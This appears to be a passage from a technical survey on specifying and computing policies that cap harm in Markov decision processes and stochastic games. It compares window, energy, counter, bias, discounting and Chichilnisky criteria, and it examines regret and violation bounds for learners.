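Many deployed systems face both accidents and deliberate misuse, and a stochastic game can model both. Doyen and colleagues extend the prefix-independent window objectives to such games. They ask whether a policy can succeed with positive probability, with probability 1, or with probability at least p. With a fixed window, the first two questions take polynomial time, and with bounded windows they are in NP and coNP. The question for a general p is in NP and coNP for both fixed and bounded windows. This matches the bound for the much simpler problem of reaching a target with probability at least p in such a game, so improving it would require a major advance.

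Their solution reduces the stochastic game to ordinary games in which the opponent also controls chance. This works because if the policy can win the stochastic game with positive probability from some state, there is also a state from which it is certain to win the ordinary game. To find all the states with a positive probability of success, an algorithm can solve the ordinary game, delete the winning states and every state from which the policy can reach them with positive probability, and repeat on the rest. When the ordinary game has no winning state left, no remaining state has a positive probability of success. The policy needs no more memory than in an ordinary game.

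The reduction requires a prefix-independent objective. With the direct objective, reaching a winning state isn't enough, because a window may already have stayed open too long on the way.

### A certain limit combined with better odds

A designer may want a loose limit that holds on every run and a stricter one that holds almost always. Gaba and Guha study policies that maximise the expected window value of a run while guaranteeing a minimum. The window value is the highest average payoff that, from some point on, every window achieves within ℓ steps. When payoffs are the negative of harm, it corresponds to the tightest cap on average harm that the run eventually stays within. The minimum can hold on every run, with probability 1, or with a stated probability. All three versions of the problem take polynomial time for a fixed window and are in NP and coNP for bounded windows, so adding the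 guarantee makes the problem no harder. The guarantee with a stated probability may require the policy to choose at random, while the other two don't.

For the guarantee on every run, the algorithm first deletes the states from which the policy can't secure the minimum. For each remaining state v, it computes λ_v, the highest window value that the policy can secure there against an opponent. It then replaces the payoff on every arrow with −1 and adds a loop with payoff λ_v to each state v where the policy chooses the next move. A standard solver finds the policy with the best expected long-run average in this altered model. That policy travels to a state with a high λ_v and stays on its loop. The −1 payoffs only discourage it from travelling forever. The altered model no longer includes the harm on the original arrows.

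For example, suppose an AI system causes a harm of 0.005 every hour in its current mode. It can try to switch to a harmless mode, but each attempt takes an hour, causes an incident with harm 1, and succeeds with probability 1 percent. The cap of 0.01 has to hold on every run, with windows of 100 hours. After a failed attempt, the running total of the window is −0.99 and rises by 0.005 an hour, so the window needs 199 hours to close. Each failure therefore breaks the 100-hour limit, but Fix(100) allows any finite number of breaks. The policy can try up to 459 times and then give up. It succeeds with a probability of just over 99 percent and causes about 99 incidents on average in little more than four days. More attempts would raise the expected value further, so no policy is optimal, but the algorithm can find one whose value is as close to the optimum as the designer likes. Gaba and Guha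 describe the same plan for one of their MDPs, where the policy tries some large number of times and then retreats to a state with a safe value.

Gaba replaces the expected value with a second limit, which has to hold either with probability 1 or with a probability as close to 1 as desired. For a single objective in an MDP, these two requirements are equivalent, but Gaba shows that they differ once the first limit must hold on every run. In the example, suppose the second limit is a cap of zero, which the system can meet only in the harmless mode. With 100-hour windows, a policy that kept trying to reach that mode forever could fail on every attempt, and such a run would violate the first limit. The policy therefore has to give up at some point, so it can succeed with probability 99 percent or 99.9 percent but not 100 percent.

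With windows of 199 hours, the system can instead make one attempt every 199 hours, letting each window close before it tries again. Every run stays within the cap of 0.01, and the system reaches the harmless mode with probability 1, after 2.3 years on average. This policy also meets DirFix(199), so the limit on harm applies from the first hour. A longer window is formally a weaker requirement, and this policy is possible because a 199-hour window can include a failed attempt and still meet the cap.

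Both of Gaba's problems take polynomial time for fixed windows and are in NP and coNP for bounded ones, the same as for either limit by itself. The two problems differ more in how much memory the policy needs. If the second limit must hold with probability 1, the policy may need as many memory values as there are states or steps in the window, whichever is larger. It never needs more than about |S|·ℓ, which is 50,000 for 50 states and a window of 1,000 steps. If a probability near 1 is enough, the policy has to count its attempts, and the count can be very large. For example, if an attempt succeeds only when 20 fair coin tosses all come up heads, a 99 percent chance of success takes about 4.8 million attempts.

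With two long-run average requirements, a policy can alternate forever between a mode that secures the limit that must hold with certainty and a mode that secures the better odds, running each for longer and longer. Gaba notes that this method fails for windows, because the policy has only a bounded number of steps in which to satisfy both requirements.

### What prefix independence gives the algorithm designer

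The attractor step, the method of good end components and the reduction from stochastic to ordinary games all depend on prefix independence in the same way. Once a policy can reach a winning state, it has won, whatever happened earlier. An algorithm can therefore solve a model one region at a time and join the partial policies, without checking what a run accumulated before entering the next region.

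It also means that the best result a policy can still achieve depends only on the current state. A policy that is optimal from every state remains optimal after a mistake, an attack or an unlucky outcome. Game theorists call this subgame optimality. An operator can restart such a system in the middle of a run, or replace a faulty policy with a new one, without reconstructing the history. The policies are often simple, and memoryless ones suffice for a single long-run average or bounded window objective in a game.

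The direct objective keeps part of this. It is closed under suffixes, so the policy can stay within the states from which it wins, whatever an opponent does. An operator can also restart the system whenever every window has closed. If the operator restarts it while a window is open, the counter must carry over, because otherwise the system gets a new allowance before it has made up its earlier losses.

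For a cap on harm, a prefix-independent objective is worth using only if it saves enough computation to justify the early harm it allows. With one cap, an opponent and a window of a few thousand steps, the direct policy takes less computation. With chance and countable incidents, the direct objective requires a model some 10,000 times larger, which is still manageable for 50 states. Prefix independence saves the most computation when harm comes in many finely graded sizes or the model is already large. Even then, a designer can reduce the computation for the direct objective by rounding each harm up to one of a few sizes, because a policy that meets the cap with the rounded harms also meets it with the true ones.

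## Other ways to make early harm count

A direct window objective limits harm from the first hour, but it needs a much larger model when outcomes depend on chance, and it can need exponential memory when there are several caps. Designers can instead put a floor under the running total, store past harm in the state, use early performance to choose between policies with the same long-run average, or score the near and distant future separately.

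### A floor under the running total

Under an energy objective, the system starts with a credit. Each payoff adds to the credit or subtracts from it, and the total must never go below zero. *Limit Your Consumption! Finding Bounds in Average-energy Games* (2015) calls this the lower-bounded energy objective.

With a starting credit of 9.99, total harm over the first n steps is at most 0.01·n + 9.99. That allows at most 10 incidents on the first day and 97 in the first year, the same as DirFix(1,000). If a policy starts with 1,000 incidents, its credit falls below the floor at hour 11, and the violation is visible in the log.

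A total-payoff objective is weaker, since later clean hours can make up for any early burst of harm. It also has lower and upper versions, which Chatterjee and colleagues note differ for total payoff even when there is only one payoff. If the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, its upper limit is 0 and its lower limit is −1, so the run meets a threshold of 0 under the upper version but not the lower.

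To compute a policy for the floor, let e(s) be the smallest credit that is enough from state s. Then

e(s) = min or max, over all arrows s → s′, of max{0, e(s′) − w},

with the minimum where the policy chooses and the maximum where the opponent does. The algorithm starts with 0 everywhere and raises the values until nothing changes. A state where they would rise forever has no sufficient credit.

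In the previous section's game, state A leads to a good state D either directly, at a loss of 8, or through B, at a loss of 1 and then 3. The usual policy for Fix(3) goes straight to D because it ignores losses on the way. Here e(D) is 0, e(B) is 3, and e(A) is the smaller of 8 and 1 + 3, which is 4, so the policy goes through B.

According to *Fast Algorithms for Energy Games in Special Cases* (2023), the best deterministic algorithms for energy games take time at most proportional to states × arrows × largest weight. With 50 states, 200 arrows and whole-number payoffs of +1 and −99, that is about a million operations. The largest weight grows as the cap shrinks, though, and a cap of one incident per million hours makes it about 10,000 times larger. Energy games are equivalent to mean-payoff games up to polynomial factors, so a polynomial algorithm for one would give one for the other.

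The floor's main weakness is that clean hours build up credit. After ten clean years, a system that started with a credit of 9.99 can cause about 895 incidents in a row, or a single accident with a harm of 886.

### A ceiling on the credit

A designer can stop this by limiting how much credit the system can hold. *Using Strategy Improvement to Stay Alive* (2010) studies games in which any credit above a bound b is lost. If b = 9.99 and the system starts with full credit, a clean hour at the bound adds nothing, and a burst after ten clean years can be no larger than one on the first day.

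This objective has a simple equivalent: no stretch of the run, wherever it starts, may lose more than b. Between two moments when the level is full, it changes by exactly the sum of the payoffs, so it can go negative only if some stretch loses more than b. Conversely, a stretch that loses more than b must empty a level that was at most b when the stretch began. Therefore

harm in any m consecutive steps ≤ c·m + b.

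With b = c·(ℓ − 1), this is the limit that DirFix(ℓ) implies, and the largest harm in one step is again ℓ·c. The objectives still differ, because DirFix(ℓ) also requires each loss to be made up within a window of ℓ steps. A system that causes 10 incidents in a row and then one every 100 hours forever stays above the floor, with a running total between −9.90 and −8.91, but it fails DirFix(ℓ) because its first window never closes. For limiting the number of people harmed, the difference is small, since the excess is a one-time 10 incidents.

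The ceiling also makes the policy simpler. Against an opponent, a memoryless policy is as good as any other, while a policy for DirFix(ℓ) may need ℓ − 1 memory values. A monitor still has to track the level. *Reachability Games with Relaxed Energy Constraints* (2019) finds that if the system must also reach a goal, the policy can need memory exponential in the size of the ceiling.

The ceiling has to discard surplus credit rather than forbid it. *Limit Your Consumption!* also defines a strict version, in which the level must always stay between 0 and a capacity. That makes sense for a battery or a tank that could overflow. Applied to harm, it would force a system with full credit to cause an incident, because another clean hour would push the level over the limit. The paper also studies limits on the long-run average of the level, which would penalise a clean system too, because its credit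 rises forever.

### How fragile floors are, and what happens with several

A floor is more sensitive to errors in the model than a long-run average is. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Energy Games with Special Weight Structures* (2016) points out that subtracting 1 from every weight can change the credit a state needs from 0 to infinity, because a cycle that used to break even now loses on every round. Suppose a designer expects one incident every 100 hours and the true interval is 99 hours. The average harm rises only from 0.01 to 0.0101, but each cycle loses 0.01, and a credit of 9.99 runs out after 99,000 hours, or about 11 years. The system needs to run somewhat below the cap, and even then no floor is certain to hold if every hour carries some risk of an incident.

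With several caps, floors are much easier to check than total payoffs. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every game with total-payoff limits in several dimensions, for either the lower or the upper version. Floors stay decidable, and *Fixed-Dimensional Energy Games are in Pseudo-Polynomial Time* (2015) gives an algorithm for deciding whether any starting credit is enough. For a fixed number of caps d, its running time is polynomial in the number of states and the size of the weights, although the exponent can grow like d⁴. If the designer specifies the starting credits, the problem is EXPTIME-hard with four or more caps. Floors are easier partly because extra credit never hurts a policy that must respect a floor, so an algorithm only has to find the smallest credits that suffice. A total-payoff objective lets the totals fall to any depth before they recover, and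 an algorithm can't rule out a recovery by checking a bounded range.

### Storing past harm in the state

Another approach keeps the long-run average and changes the model. The designer adds an incident counter to the state, and the eleventh incident moves the system to a failed state, where the payoff is −1 at every step forever. The average payoff is then 0.01 for a run that meets the cap of ten incidents and −1 for a run that exceeds it. The policy with the initial burst of 1,000 incidents enters the failed state at hour 11.

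The long-run average is still prefix-independent in the enlarged model, even though early incidents can now change its value. Prefix independence compares a run with the remainder of the same run after some opening stretch, and here the remainder starts with the counter where the opening left it. If the opening contained eleven incidents, the remainder starts in the failed state, and both the full run and the remainder have an average of −1. In the original model, the burst changed only the first 1,000 payoffs. Here it changes every payoff after the eleventh hour, so it changes the long-run average.

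Adding a counter that runs from 0 to 10 expands a 50-state model to 551 states, with one copy of the original states for each count and a single failed state. Counting three kinds of harm separately, each up to 10, would take about 66,500 states. The count must be kept when the system restarts, and it leaves out any harm the operators don't detect.

As it stands, the counter is a lifetime quota. A system that runs forever with at most ten incidents has a long-run average harm of 0, so the quota makes the cap of 0.01 redundant. A designer who wants to limit only the first 1,000 hours can add a clock, which raises the number of states to at most about 550,000. Storing the credit level from the previous subsection instead takes fewer states and limits harm throughout the run. The credit level has 1,000 possible values in steps of 0.01, so the model has about 50,000 states, a tenth as many as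 the model for direct windows with ℓ = 1,000.

The size of the penalty matters when outcomes depend on chance. If a policy reaches the failed state with probability p under the lifetime quota, its expected average payoff is 0.01·(1 − p) − p, which is at least 0 when p is at most about 0.0099. A cap on the expected average would therefore allow about a 1 percent chance of breaking the quota. With a payoff of −100 in the failed state instead of −1, the allowed chance falls to about 0.01 percent. If the cap had to hold almost surely, the chance would have to be zero.

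The failed state also leaves the system no reason to take care, because every action there has a payoff of −1. The designer can keep the incentive by making the payoff −1 − h, so that more incidents lower the average further.

### What rewards can express

The counter is a simple case of a general result about ω-regular objectives, which are yes/no properties of endless runs that a finite automaton can check, such as "the system always eventually answers" or "it causes at most ten incidents". *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) examines when a learning system that maximises an average reward also maximises the probability of meeting such an objective.

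Rewards that depend only on the current step are not enough to make early harm count under a long-run average objective. In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It can wait at home or drive to the station and back. A policy that makes one trip and then waits forever has the same average reward as a policy that never leaves home, because both spend all but finitely many steps waiting. So any such reward function that makes the first policy optimal also makes the second optimal, even if the designer knows every transition probability. For the same reason, a policy with an early burst of harm gets the same average reward as an otherwise identical policy without one.

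A reward machine avoids the problem. It is a small automaton that updates an internal state at every step and bases the reward on both the step and that state. For the car, the internal state records no visits, one visit, or more than one, and the reward is 1 only while the count is one. The paper proves that every ω-regular objective has a reward machine for which the policies with the best average reward also have the best chance of meeting the objective, whatever the transition probabilities are. A policy within ε of the best average reward is also within ε of the best probability of meeting the objective.

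The general construction can be exponentially large, because the machine records which transitions it has seen. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough. A harm counter can be small even without that knowledge. It can give a reward of 0 until the eleventh incident and −1 afterwards. A run's average is then −1 if it reaches eleven incidents and 0 otherwise, so the expected average is minus the probability of reaching eleven. Maximising the expected average minimises that probability, and the counter needs only 12 internal states.

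Learning an optimal policy for such an objective is harder than specifying the objective. A system can't leave the failed state once it enters, and most average-reward learning algorithms with proven convergence assume that no such state exists. The paper gives an algorithm that works without this assumption. In round k, it solves a problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k to within an error of 1/k, with probability at least 1 − 1/k². The probabilities of missing this error bound have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds miss it, and from some round on every policy is optimal. But the learner can't tell when it has reached that round, and an earlier result shows that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a bounded time.

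Kazemi and colleagues avoid traps by working only with the absolute liveness specifications described earlier. This excludes a harm counter, which treats a finite burst of harm as a violation. However, their method can rank goals by maximising an ordinary average reward among the policies most likely to meet the specification. A designer could rank safety above usefulness in the same way, with a different learning algorithm for the safety part.

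### Gain first, then bias

The remedies so far set limits. Another family of criteria ranks policies and counts early performance when the long-run averages are equal. The gain of a policy is its expected long-run average payoff. Its bias is the expected sum of the differences between its actual payoffs and its gain:

bias = lim E[(w₁ − gain) + (w₂ − gain) + … + (wₙ − gain)], as n → ∞.

A bias-optimal policy has the highest possible gain and, among the policies with that gain, the highest bias from every state. A policy that never causes an incident has a gain of 0.01 and a bias of 0. With the initial burst of 1,000 incidents, the gain is still 0.01 but the bias is −1,000, so the clean policy ranks higher. If incidents happen at square-numbered steps, the gain is still 0.01, but the sum that defines the bias falls without limit.

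But bias only breaks ties between policies with equal gain. Suppose policy A causes a steady harm of 0.00500 an hour plus 1,000 units of harm at the start, and policy B causes 0.00501 an hour throughout. Both meet the cap of 0.01. A has the higher gain, so it is the bias-optimal choice, whatever their biases. After 20 years, A has caused about 1,877 units of harm and B about 878. A's total harm drops below B's only after 1,000 / 0.00001 = 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

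Stricter criteria continue the same ordering. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the hierarchy, which uses the discounted value V_γ, the expected sum of payoffs in which the payoff t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every state,

lim (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ · (V_γ(π*) − V_γ(π)) ≥ 0, as γ → 1.

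Setting n = −1 gives gain optimality, and n = 0 gives bias optimality. A policy that is n-discount optimal for every n is Blackwell optimal, meaning it has the best discounted value for every γ from some threshold up to 1. Every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the expansion behind this ordering:

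V_γ = gain / (1 − γ) + bias + a remainder that tends to 0 as γ → 1.

As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias. Policy A has the better discounted value once 0.00001 / (1 − γ) exceeds 1,000, which requires γ above 0.99999999. Policy A is therefore also better under Blackwell optimality. Criteria beyond bias don't help with early harm. When two policies tie on gain and bias, the next criterion ranks the one whose harm comes later as better, but an incident in the second hour is as bad as the same incident in the first.

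A criterion for a real system has to weigh gain against bias. The expected total payoff over N steps is roughly N × gain + bias, so a designer who expects a system to run for 20 years can compare policies using this sum with N = 175,000. B's total is then about 998 units higher.

### Learning gain and then bias

The policy-gradient method of Dewanto and Gallagher trains a policy on gain and then on bias. It adjusts the policy's parameters in small steps that increase the gain, until the gradient of the gain is nearly zero. Then it maximises

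bias + β · log(gain − g* + ζ),

where g* is the gain reached in the first phase and ζ is the slack, which they set to 1. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the gain approaches g* − ζ, so it works as a barrier against giving up too much gain. The method can then shrink β in rounds.

For a cap on harm, a slack of 1 is far too large. Harm in the running example lies between 0 and 1 per step, so every policy's gain is within 1 of the best. When β is small, the barrier has little effect and the method maximises almost nothing but bias. A policy that causes an incident with probability 0.99 in every hour has a bias of 0, because its expected payoff never changes. A policy with one incident in the first hour and none afterwards has a bias of −1. The barrier lowers the first policy's score by only about 4.6·β, so with β below about 0.2 the method would rank the first policy above the second.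 A designer would have to set the slack to a small fraction of the cap, such as 0.001.

For small differences in gain, though, the barrier term is close to β × (gain − g*), so the score is approximately the total payoff over β steps. With β = 100, the method would choose policy B over A, and it would choose A only if β were above about 100 million. Dewanto and Gallagher present the barrier as a way to protect the gain, but a designer could set β to the planned lifetime in steps to get a trade-off that suits that lifetime.

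The experiments used six small environments, with two actions in every state. In three of them, all stationary policies have the same gain, so only bias separates them. One of these is a two-by-two grid in which a navigator gets a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches a goal, and moves in the intended direction 90 percent of the time. All 16 deterministic policies there have a gain of 0, and four of them are bias-optimal. In the other three environments, gains differ. One has four deterministic policies, with gains of 0.67, 1.33 and 4. The right choice is the policy with a gain of 4, even though its bias is −1 and two policies with lower gains have biases of 0.22 and 1.11.

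Each policy had only two parameters, and the experiments started from 1,681 combinations of them. Tuning gave a starting β of 0.1 where all gains tie and 100 where they differ, and a designer can't know in advance which value to use. A simplified matrix for rescaling the updates worked reasonably well, though it accounts for only two steps of the opening stretch.

These tests don't show that the method works for a large system. The method estimates the bias gradient from 16 trials per update, each starting afresh and running until the system settles. If the system causes harm early in a run, it would repeat that harm 16 times per update, which is acceptable only in simulation. The method also assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single group of states, so it can't be combined with a harm counter that has a failed state.

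### Discounting and how far it reaches

Discounting counts early harm directly. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* relates the discount factor γ to a process's lifetime by showing that if the process ends with probability 1 − γ at every step, its expected total cost equals the discounted sum. For a process with hourly steps and a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years, γ is about 0.999998. With that value, the discounted harm is about 3,456 for policy A and 2,461 for policy B, so policy B is better by this criterion.

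When discounted average harm is capped, a lower discount factor allows a smaller opening burst of harm but gives less weight to later harm. Suppose the discounted average, (1 − γ)·Σ γᵗhₜ, may not exceed 0.01. With γ = 0.999998, a system can start with about 4,900 incidents in a row, one every hour for more than 200 days. With γ = 0.999, it can start with at most 10. But the discounted sum then gives almost no weight to anything after the first few months, so a system that has no incidents for 4,603 hours can cause one every hour after that, forever.

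Choosing γ to get the best policy is no easier. In one of Denis's examples, an agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place where the reward is 1 per step. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever ε exceeds γᴴ, so the right γ depends on a distance the designer may not know. Even with the right γ, a policy with nearly the best discounted value may not be gain-optimal.

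Economists have also argued that discounting is unfair to later people. Nakamura (2025), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, notes that a rate of 1 percent per period gives a person 100 periods away 37 percent of the weight of a person today, and defends the long-run average because it treats all generations equally. Nakamura also shows that as the discount factor rises towards 1, the normalised discounted sum tends to the long-run average whenever that average exists, so raising the factor towards 1 doesn't produce a compromise between the two criteria.

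Diamond proved in 1965 that no continuous ranking of endless streams can be impartial between any two generations and also count every change that benefits one generation and leaves the others no worse off as an improvement. Nakamura keeps impartiality and continuity, but the only improvements his axioms require a ranking to count are those in which every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. Preventing the first 1,000 incidents helps people in 1,000 hours and no one afterwards, so his axioms don't require a ranking to count it as an improvement, and the long-run average doesn't count it.

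### Chichilnisky's criterion

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a sum of two terms as a model of sustainable development. She called a criterion a dictatorship of the present if events far enough in the future can never change its ranking, and a dictatorship of the future if only the distant future counts. Discounting is an example of the first and the long-run average an example of the second. Her criterion gives positive weight to both. Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, write it for continuous time as

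(1 − α)·δ·∫ e^(−δt)·u dt + α·lim U,

where u is the benefit at time t, δ is the discount rate, U is the benefit that counts in the limit, and α is a weight between 0 and 1.

For harm, the natural version is (1 − α) times the discounted average harm plus α times the long-run average harm, because when incidents recur forever, the harm per step has an average but no limit. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.999 and a cap of 0.01 on the score, the policy with 1,000 initial incidents scores 0.32 and fails. A system that is clean for half a year and then causes an incident every hour scores more than 0.5 and also fails. A system that causes incidents only at the start can cause at most 20 and still pass.

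The criterion still allows late bursts of harm. If the system causes no harm for its first 3,911 hours, about 163 days, it can cause any finite number of incidents in a row and still meet the cap. The discounted term gives everything after that point a total weight of less than 0.01, and the long-run term ignores every finite burst.

The second problem is time inconsistency: the plan that looks best today stops looking best later. Suppose a system causes 0.005 units of harm an hour and can switch to a harmless mode at any time, at the price of 8 units of harm in the hour of the switch. Switching at once causes the least total harm and pays for itself within 1,600 hours. On the score above, switching after t hours gives

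0.0025 + 0.0015·γᵗ.

As long as the system eventually switches, waiting longer always improves the score, because it moves the 8 units further into the discounted future and leaves the long-run term at 0. No switching date is therefore best. Never switching gives 0.005, which is worse than switching at once (0.004). If the system recalculates each hour from its current position, it will put off the switch every time and end up with the worst result.

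A designer could fix the switching time at the start. Switching at hour 5,000 gives a score within half a percent of the lowest possible, but it causes 33 units of harm instead of 8. The plan also works only if nobody recalculates at hour 5,000.

Ekeland and colleagues prove a general version of this. Only exponential discounting preserves the ranking of two plans as time passes, and a mixture of discount rates does not. For Chichilnisky's criterion, maximising can even give an infinite value, so they look for equilibrium strategies, which are rules that no later decision-maker has reason to abandon if everyone after them follows the same rule. They find a continuum of such strategies, leading to different long-run levels of capital. The criterion alone therefore doesn't determine what the system will do, which is a serious defect in a specification that a reviewer has to check.

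### How the remedies compare

The table uses a cap of 0.01 and steps of one hour. Each burst consists of consecutive incidents, and the late burst comes after ten years without incidents.

| Objective | Largest burst at the start | Largest late burst | Largest single harm | Computing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed window, ℓ = 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Polynomial in states and ℓ against an opponent; exponential with several caps |
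| Floor of −9.99 on the running total | 10 | About 895 | 10 at first, about 886 after ten clean years | About as hard as a long-run average; decidable with several caps |
| The same floor, with credit capped at 9.99 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Fast if weights are small; no memory needed against an opponent |
| Total payoff of at least 0 | Any size, if later clean hours make up for it | Any size, on the same condition | Any size, on the same condition | As hard as a long-run average with one cap; undecidable in general with several |
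| Counter that fails the system at the eleventh incident | 10 | 10, minus earlier incidents | No limit if it counts events, 10 if it adds up harm | A long-run average on a model 11 times larger |
| Highest gain, then highest bias | No limit | No limit | No limit | Policy iteration if the model is known |
| Discounted average, γ = 0.999 | 10 | No limit, even forever | 10 at first, growing as weights shrink | Fast if the model is known |
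| Chichilnisky's criterion, α = 0.5, γ = 0.999 | 20 | Any finite size | 20 at first, growing as weights shrink | A best policy may not exist |

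## Harm done while a policy is still learning

A system with an accurate model can compute a policy that limits harm from the first step, but a system that learns in use starts without such a model and may discover that an action is harmful only by taking it. Theorems about learners usually bound how fast the harm grows, which is enough to meet a limit on long-run average harm but does not cap the total.

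### Regret and violation

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) study this problem in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. A CMDP, or constrained MDP, is an MDP in which the policy should earn as much reward as possible while another average stays within a cap. They judge a learner by two sums. Regret is the reward the learner has missed: at each step, the best average reward of any compliant policy minus the reward the learner received. Violation is the harm beyond the cap:

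violation(T) = total harm over T steps − c·T.

This is the running total of payoffs with its sign reversed, the same excess over the allowance that the earlier sections used.

A bound is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T. A learner whose total violation after T steps is √T reaches 1,000 by step 1,000,000, an average of 0.001 a step. As with the incidents at square-numbered steps, the average violation tends to 0 while the total grows without limit.

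The square root comes from the difficulty of telling similar actions apart. It takes on the order of a million trials to distinguish two actions whose average payoffs differ by 0.001, and a learner that picks each of them half the time over a million steps loses 500 units of payoff. Yu and colleagues note that √T is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that must control both regret and violation.

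Their guarantee applies at a single step T, which the designer must choose in advance because the algorithm's settings depend on it. Suppose T is a million hours, the cap is 0.01 incidents per hour and the violation at T is at most √T. The bound by itself would allow 11,000 incidents in the first 11,000 hours, about 15 months, and none in the following 113 years.

### The best proved rates

For problems with no resets, most of the recent results assume that the model is weakly communicating, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other, except for some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Yu and colleagues list the rates proved under this assumption. In 2022, Chen, Jain and Luo proved a rate of T^(2/3) for models with finitely many states, and √T with a second method that nobody knows how to run efficiently. In 2023, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff proved T^(3/4) for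 an efficient method on larger models with a linear structure, and a 2026 paper improved that to T^(2/3). The September 2026 algorithm of Yu and colleagues is, to their knowledge, the first efficient one to reach √T for finite models.

| Bound on violation | After one year | After a million hours | Time until the excess averages 0.01 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(3/4) | 905 | 31,623 | 11,400 years |
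| T^(2/3) | 425 | 10,000 | 114 years |
| T^(1/2) | 94 | 1,000 | 1.1 years |

The bound of Yu and colleagues includes the factor S²A, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 50 states and four actions, that factor is 10,000. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound after T hours would be 10,000·√T, which is larger than T for the first 100 million hours. Harm is at most 1 an hour, so the bound would rule out nothing for about 11,400 years.

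The algorithm does far better than that in simulation. Yu and colleagues ran it for 32,000 steps on a small chain of states where the rewarding action breaks the constraint. Its violation grew sublinearly, while the violation of two earlier methods grew in proportion to time.

The method stores the violation so far in the state, like the counters in the previous section, and subtracts from the reward any increase in a penalty on that violation. The penalty is zero while the violation is negative, then grows as its square, and finally grows linearly. Because the penalty is zero while the violation is negative, clean hours build up credit, as they do under a floor on the running total.

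### Sublinear regret is enough for the best average

Wang and Si prove that a learner can match the best long-run average that any policy could guarantee, assuming the true model belongs to a given set and stays the same throughout the run. A policy is robust-optimal if its worst-case average over the set is the best possible. They prove that a policy is robust-optimal if its expected regret grows sublinearly in every model of the set, for any starting state and any rewards.

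If regret divided by T tends to 0, the learner's long-run average in each model equals the best average that model permits. The learner therefore guarantees the smallest of these best averages, and no policy can guarantee more. A long-run average gives the learner the same score as a policy that knew the model from the start, so it doesn't reflect the harm caused by learning.

Such learners exist only if mistakes are reversible. Wang and Si give an example with two buttons, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. The left button is the good one in the first model, and the right button is the good one in the second. The learner chooses once and can't choose again. It must give one of the buttons a probability of at most one half, so in the model where that button is good, it loses at least half a unit of reward per step on average. No learner can avoid this loss in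 both models, because the only evidence arrives after the decision. This problem doesn't arise in a weakly communicating set of models.

Many learning algorithms, like the one above, need to know T in advance. Wang and Si adapt them to endless runs by restarting them in epochs that double in length and discarding all earlier data at each restart. The regret remains sublinear, but if the first epoch lasts one step, the learner restarts about 20 times in its first million steps and may repeat its harmful experiments each time.

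### How bad the transient can be

To measure what the average leaves out, Wang and Si define the transient value of a policy. Let α* be the best average that a policy can guarantee over the whole set of models, r the payoff at a step, and w(T) a positive weight that never increases with T. Then

TV_w is the smallest value, over all models, of lim inf w(T) · E[(r₁ − α*) + … + (r_T − α*)] as T → ∞.

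If the weight is always 1, the transient value is the expected total gain or loss against α*. With a single model whose best policy never causes harm, the initial burst of 1,000 incidents has a transient value of −1,000, the same as its bias. If the weight is 1/T, the transient value is the shortfall in the long-run average. Weights in between, such as 1/√T, show whether a loss grows faster than a given rate.

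With a weight of 1, the transient value can't exceed the span of the bias (the largest difference in bias between two states) in a worst-case model. It has no lower limit. For any weight such that T·w(T) grows without bound, Wang and Si construct a policy with the best possible long-run average and a transient value of minus infinity. So a policy can be optimal on average while its losses grow faster than √T, T^0.99 or any other rate slower than T.

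Their construction needs one state, a good action and a bad one. For the weight 1/√T, a version in terms of harm has checkpoints at steps 16, 256, 4,096 and so on, with the n-th at step 16ⁿ. The policy behaves well after each checkpoint, then causes enough incidents just before the next that 1/n of all steps up to the n-th checkpoint are incidents. This fraction tends to 0, so the policy meets even a cap of zero on the long-run average. At the fifth checkpoint, after 120 years, it has caused 209,715 incidents. The loss at the n-th checkpoint divided by √T is 4ⁿ/n, which grows without limit.

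Ordinary learners also have unbounded losses because they never stop exploring. Their regret grows as about √T, so their transient value at a weight of 1 can fall to minus infinity, though more slowly than in this example.

### Testing the worst case before learning

Wang and Si then construct a policy whose transient value stays above a fixed number. It begins by following the optimal policy for the worst-case model, the one whose best achievable average is lowest. Meanwhile it tests whether the observed transitions fit that model, and it starts to learn only if they don't.

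The test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed transitions averaged over many alternative models, divided by their probability under the worst-case model. If the worst-case model is true, the expected value of this ratio never exceeds 1, so the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/ρ is at most ρ. (The insurance bound on falls in the running total relied on the same argument.) The policy rejects the model when the ratio reaches 1/ρ or when it sees a transition that the model rules out. If the model is false in a way that the test can detect, the expected delay grows only with log(1/ρ), so the designer can make false alarms very rare with little extra delay in rejecting a false model.

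Epoch j lasts 2^j steps and uses ρ = 2^(−ζj), for a number ζ above 1 that the designer sets. After a rejection the policy runs a standard learning algorithm until the epoch ends, and then returns to the worst-case policy with a fresh test. A false alarm in epoch j costs at most the epoch's length, 2^j, so its expected cost is at most 2^(−(ζ−1)j). With ζ = 2, these costs are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1 over an endless run. Each false alarm can also cost one span of the bias, because the policy has to start again from wherever the learner left it. The full bound is

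TV ≥ −(2^ζ / (2^ζ − 1)) · span − 1 / (2^(ζ−1) − 1).

If the starting state can make a difference of at most 20 units, the expected loss with ζ = 2 is at most about 28 units, however long the system runs. The loss of a learner with √T regret can grow without limit as the run gets longer.

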